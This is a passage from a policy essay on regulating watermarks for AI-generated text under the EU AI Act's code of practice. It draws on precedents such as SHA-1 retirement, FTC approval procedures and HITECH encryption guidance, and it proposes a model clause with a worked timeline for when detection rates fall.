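The last row includes a date, so the drafters could set one when they wanted to. The other rules would be stronger if the AI Office had to publish, on a set date, its view of whether the condition still held.

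One provision is worth copying unchanged. A company that retires a detector must replace it with one that performs at least as well and can still read the old marks. If the company closes or stops offering its detector without a replacement, it must hand the detector to the authorities. Marked text can circulate for years, so it should remain readable by a detector after the company adopts a new watermark.

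The code is weaker on failures. Signatories must follow up and correct any substantiated shortcoming, including one that an outsider reports to them, but they don't have to tell the authority about it unless asked. The authority may therefore learn that a watermark has stopped working only from news reports.

### What does signing the code prove?

The code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, but some lawyers expected signatories to gain a presumption of compliance. The law firm Wilson Sonsini told clients in June 2026 that following the code would create one. Friedl, writing in Verfassungsblog, expected the same if the Commission approved the code, which he thought likely.

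The Commission has endorsed the code, but less strongly than the original Act allowed. The Act let it approve a code by an implementing act, a binding decision that would have given the code general validity throughout the EU. Instead, the Commission issued an opinion on 8 July that the code was adequate, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed the next day, according to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The Digital Omnibus then changed the procedure. A BILL legislative alert from before its adoption describes it as removing the Commission's power to approve codes by implementing act. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* explains that a single Commission opinion, issued after consulting the Board, now has the same legal effects as the two earlier assessments.

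Those effects probably don't include a presumption. The Commission says that signatories "can rely on" the code to demonstrate compliance. For general-purpose models, the AI Act uses similar words about codes but grants a "presumption of conformity" only to companies that follow harmonised standards, so the legislators evidently knew how to create a presumption but didn't write one for codes.

The statement that adherence is "not conclusive" leaves open whether adherence creates a presumption of compliance, because it rules out only a presumption that nobody could rebut. A rebuttable presumption would still matter when the evidence is unclear. Suppose an authority finds three false positives in 299 human-written texts, which is too small a sample to show whether the true rate is above or below 1%. The signatory would win if there were a presumption. Otherwise, the authority could treat the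 signature as useful evidence and still ask for a larger test.

The European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) says that enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they adhere to the code. According to the law firm Reed Smith, authorities may also treat adherence as a reason to reduce a fine. Companies that don't sign have to show that their own measures are adequate, may have to compare them with the code's, and can expect more requests for information. The Commission says about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July.

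Signing also has a downside. The code uses "will" for measures that a signatory must meet to comply with Article 50(2). Missing any of these measures counts against the signatory, even though meeting them all doesn't prove compliance.

The promise about enforcement also carries a risk for the public. An authority that monitors adherence may check whether a company ran its tests rather than whether its marks are robust and reliable, as the Article requires. Faegre Drinker stresses that signing is not a safe harbour and that authorities can still investigate what signatories have implemented. They should use that power to check detection rates. In its final guidelines, the European Commission (2026) also states that marks without a means of detection don't satisfy Article 50(2), so an authority has a legal basis for asking about both the marks and the means of detecting them.

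### Retiring SHA-1 in stages

Cryptographers have more experience than most regulators in withdrawing a technique before it fails completely. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and document-signing software signs that fingerprint. An attacker who can create a collision, meaning two files with the same fingerprint, can take the signature from a harmless file and use it on a harmful one.

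SHA-1, which NIST adopted in 1995, produces 160-bit fingerprints. Finding a collision by trial and error takes about 2⁸⁰ attempts. In 2005, Xiaoyun Wang and two colleagues announced a method that would need about 2⁶⁹, roughly 2,000 times fewer. In 2006, before anyone had produced a collision, NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for new signatures by the end of 2010.

NIST later extended that deadline to the end of 2013. In the meantime, it called the use of SHA-1 for new signatures "deprecated", meaning agencies could continue but had to accept some risk. They could still use SHA-1 to check old signatures and for some purposes that don't depend on avoiding collisions. In 2017, researchers at Google and a Dutch institute, CWI, produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. In 2022, NIST announced that it would end the remaining uses by 31 December 2030.

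NIST acted on a published weakness in SHA-1 eleven years before anyone demonstrated the attack, so the 2017 collision did less damage than it might have. NIST also judged each use of SHA-1 separately, and a regulator could do that with text watermarks. For example, it could accept a watermark for keeping a company's own output out of training data but rule it out as evidence against students.

But taking 25 years to retire a technique completely is far too slow for AI, because an attack on a watermark can go from an idea to a free tool in weeks. The decline of SHA-1 was also unusually easy to follow, because cryptographers could state how many attempts an attack needed.

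### Approving techniques one at a time

US law requires many websites and apps to get a parent's consent before they collect personal data from children under 13. The FTC's rule lists acceptable methods of checking that the person consenting is a parent. Since 2013, the rule has also let anyone apply for approval of a new method. The applicant has to explain how the method meets the legal standard, and the FTC invites public comments and must decide within 120 days. The FTC has used this procedure to approve, for example, a method that compares a parent's face with the photo on an identity document.

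In 2023 the Entertainment Software Rating Board and two companies, Yoti and SuperAwesome, asked the FTC to approve facial age estimation, in which software estimates from a photo whether the person is an adult. The FTC refused in March 2024 but did not find that the method failed. NIST was about to publish an evaluation of such software, including Yoti's, and the FTC expected the results to help, so it left the applicants free to apply again.

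NIST published the evaluation two months later. It had tested six algorithms and found that none was best in all conditions. On a set of visa photos, the best algorithm was wrong by 3.1 years on average, compared with 4.3 years for the best one in 2014. Error rates were almost always higher for women. An average error of about three years is small enough to tell most ten-year-olds from most parents, but an adult's face doesn't show that the adult is the child's parent. When the FTC revised its rule in 2025, it added face matching and another method that it had approved earlier, but not facial age estimation.

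The refusal was a good way to treat an immature technique, because the FTC identified the missing evidence and knew when to expect it. But the procedure starts only when somebody applies, so NIST's results did not oblige the FTC to reconsider.

### Lists and standards that need revisiting

Congress tried to solve that problem for health data by requiring annual updates. Under the 2009 HITECH Act, hospitals must tell patients about breaches of "unsecured" health information. The law leaves the choice of encryption methods to the Department of Health and Human Services, which must publish guidance on which technologies make data unreadable to outsiders and update it every year. A hospital generally doesn't have to report the theft of a laptop encrypted in line with the guidance, as long as the thief doesn't have the key.

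The Act also set a default in case HHS missed the deadline for its first guidance. A method would count if it made the data unreadable and an accredited standards organisation had endorsed it. HHS met the deadline in April 2009. But Congress provided no default for a missed update, and HHS has changed the list very little since. The 2009 wording relies partly on FIPS 140-2, which NIST replaced with FIPS 140-3 in 2019. The damage has been limited because the guidance refers to NIST publications for the details, and NIST has kept revising those.

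The EU has a procedure for challenging inadequate standards. When the Commission publishes a reference to a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, products that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the law. A member state or the European Parliament can formally object that the standard doesn't meet the law's requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw its recognition. In 2010, for example, it withdrew recognition from a standard for fall arresters, the devices that catch a worker who slips from a ladder.

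The Commission can also restrict recognition from the start. In January 2025 it recognised a set of cybersecurity standards for internet-connected radio equipment, but refused the presumption of conformity to devices that let users go without a password. This approach would suit watermarks well. An authority could recognise a test only for texts of 400 tokens or more until someone had shown that it worked for shorter ones.

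Only governments and the Parliament can make a formal objection, so a researcher who defeats a technique in a harmonised standard has to persuade one of them to object. The code on marking is not a harmonised standard, so they can't use this procedure against it.

### Legal limits on rules that change

A rule that changes with the evidence can treat people unfairly if they can't find out what it currently requires. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the US Supreme Court threw out findings of indecency against broadcasters because the regulator had tightened its policy after the programmes aired. EU law has a similar principle of legal certainty. A regulator can therefore raise a minimum detection rate, but should apply it only to what companies do after they have had notice. State-of-the-art clauses are vulnerable to the same objection because a company can't know which figure an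 authority will later decide was the state of the art, so publishing the figures would protect companies as well as the public.

Legislators also can't leave the decision entirely to industry. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, with the miners' agreement, set working hours for their competitors. The Court confirmed in 2025 that an agency may rely on a private body's work if the agency keeps the final say. When a federal regulation incorporates a private standard, later editions of the standard have no effect until the agency adopts them. In the EU, the Court of Justice has restricted delegating broad discretion to outside bodies since *Meroni* in 1958. The code on marking respects this limit by having the AI Office endorse benchmarks that a taskforce of companies and others may help develop. That protects the public only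 if the office has enough expertise to reject a poor benchmark.

People also need to be able to read the rules. Standards organisations sell many of their standards, and in 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had been wrong to refuse access to four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. EU law also limits the tar and nicotine in cigarettes, as measured by ISO standards that the EU had not published. In a Dutch case from 2022, an anti-smoking foundation complained that the test machine measures less than people inhale, because it leaves open tiny holes in the filter that smokers cover with their fingers. The Court of Justice held that the unpublished standards could bind manufacturers, who had access to them, but not the general public.

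For watermarks, the authority can publish the test's limits and range of conditions, as the EU does for road tests of cars, and keep the rest secret so that companies can't tune their products to it. A company would know that testers will replace up to a tenth of the words, but not which words.

### A model clause for text watermarks

The following clause combines the devices above. No legislature has adopted it, and its figures are illustrative, so a legislator would need to check them against current tests.

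1. *Property.* A provider must mark free-form text longer than 200 tokens so that its detector recognises the text, both unaltered and after ordinary editing.
2. *Metric.* Performance means the detection rate at a false positive rate of no more than 1%. The provider measures both rates after the same edits.
3. *Recognised test.* The authority publishes a test that specifies the kinds of text, the range of edits and the minimum detection rates. It may lower a minimum only in a published decision that includes the results and its reasons.
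4. *Default.* If no recognised test is in force, an independent laboratory measures the rates on at least 1,000 marked and 1,000 unmarked texts of 400 tokens, unaltered and with a tenth of the words replaced. The provider publishes the results. The detector must recognise at least 80% of the unaltered marked texts.
5. *Failures.* A provider that learns that ordinary editing cuts its detection rate more than 10 percentage points below its published figure must tell the authority within 10 working days and correct the figure within 30 days. If it does both, the authority may not fine it for the fall itself before the transition period ends.
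6. *Review.* The authority reviews the test every year, and within 60 days of a report or a credible independent test that shows such a fall. If it misses the 60-day deadline, its acceptance of the technique ends six months later.
7. *Expiry.* Acceptance of a technique ends two years after the tests that supported it, unless the provider submits new results that meet the minimum rates.
8. *Transition.* A new edit or a higher minimum binds providers six months after the authority publishes it. A provider that changes its watermark must keep a detector that reads the old one.

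Existing techniques can meet the default minimum, since OpenAI reports a detection rate of 95% for unedited psychology passages of that length. If a detector wrongly flags no more than four of 1,000 unmarked texts, its false positive rate is below 1% at 95% confidence. The default sets no minimum for edited text because there is too little independent evidence to choose one, but publishing the results would produce that evidence.

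The fifth paragraph protects companies that report a failure, because a bare duty to report would discourage them from testing. Under the sixth, a technique loses its legal standing if the authority does nothing, a case Congress did not provide for in the annual encryption guidance. This is harsh on a provider whose authority is merely understaffed, which can happen, as the long queues for validating cryptographic modules show. The opposite default would be worse, because a watermark that no longer worked would keep its legal standing until the authority acted.

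The AI Office could introduce part of this without new legislation by endorsing a benchmark under the code. The duty to report failures would need a change to the code, and binding minimum rates for companies that haven't signed it would probably need a change to the Act.

### When the detection rate falls

Suppose the authority's test requires detectors to recognise 75% of 400-token texts after someone has replaced a tenth of the words. A provider's watermark reaches 82%, about what the simple green-list scheme would achieve, and the authority accepts it based on tests dated 1 March 2027.

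That summer, a popular email program begins to rephrase its users' drafts automatically. On 4 October, university researchers publish a test in which they ran 200 marked texts through the program. The provider's detector recognised only 60 of them afterwards, or 30%. The true rate is very likely between 24% and 37%, so sampling error can't explain the fall. The provider learns of the result the same day.

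| Date | Who acts | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2027 | Provider | Report the result to the authority |
| 3 November 2027 | Provider | Publish the corrected detection rate |
| 17 December 2027 | Authority | Decide whether to change the test |
| 17 June 2028 | Provider | Meet the new test, if the authority has changed it |
| 1 March 2029 | Provider | Submit new results in any case |

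The provider should start looking for a better technique without waiting for the authority's decision. It may argue that the researchers used unusual texts, but it still has to report the result and can send its own data with the report. Schools and newsrooms that use the detector will see the corrected figure by 3 November and should then stop treating the absence of a mark as a sign that a person wrote the text.

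The authority first has to decide whether the program's changes count as ordinary editing. They clearly do if millions of people use the program without thinking about watermarks. The authority should then run watermarked texts from several providers through the program, along with human-written texts, because rephrasing can also change the false positive rate.

The decision depends on how well other watermarks survive rephrasing. If a competitor's affordable technique still recognises 78% of the rephrased texts, the authority can add the program to the test and keep the minimum at 75%. The provider then has until 17 June to improve its watermark or license a better one. If no technique exceeds 35%, the authority can set a separate, lower minimum for rephrased text, but it must publish the results and its reasons. The public will then know that the watermark rarely survives a common program,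 which might never be disclosed under a bare state-of-the-art clause.

The provider has not broken the rule by marking text between October and June with a watermark the authority had accepted, because the new test applies only after the transition. But if the provider had discovered the problem in its own tests in August and said nothing, the authority could fine it for failing to report, even if it had repaired the watermark by October.

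The whole sequence takes eight and a half months, compared with the four years it took to withdraw Makena after its failed trial. That is still slow compared with how fast software changes, but the clause requires the published figure to be corrected within 30 days. For a watermark, this correction matters more than the replacement because the main danger is that people trust the watermark too much.
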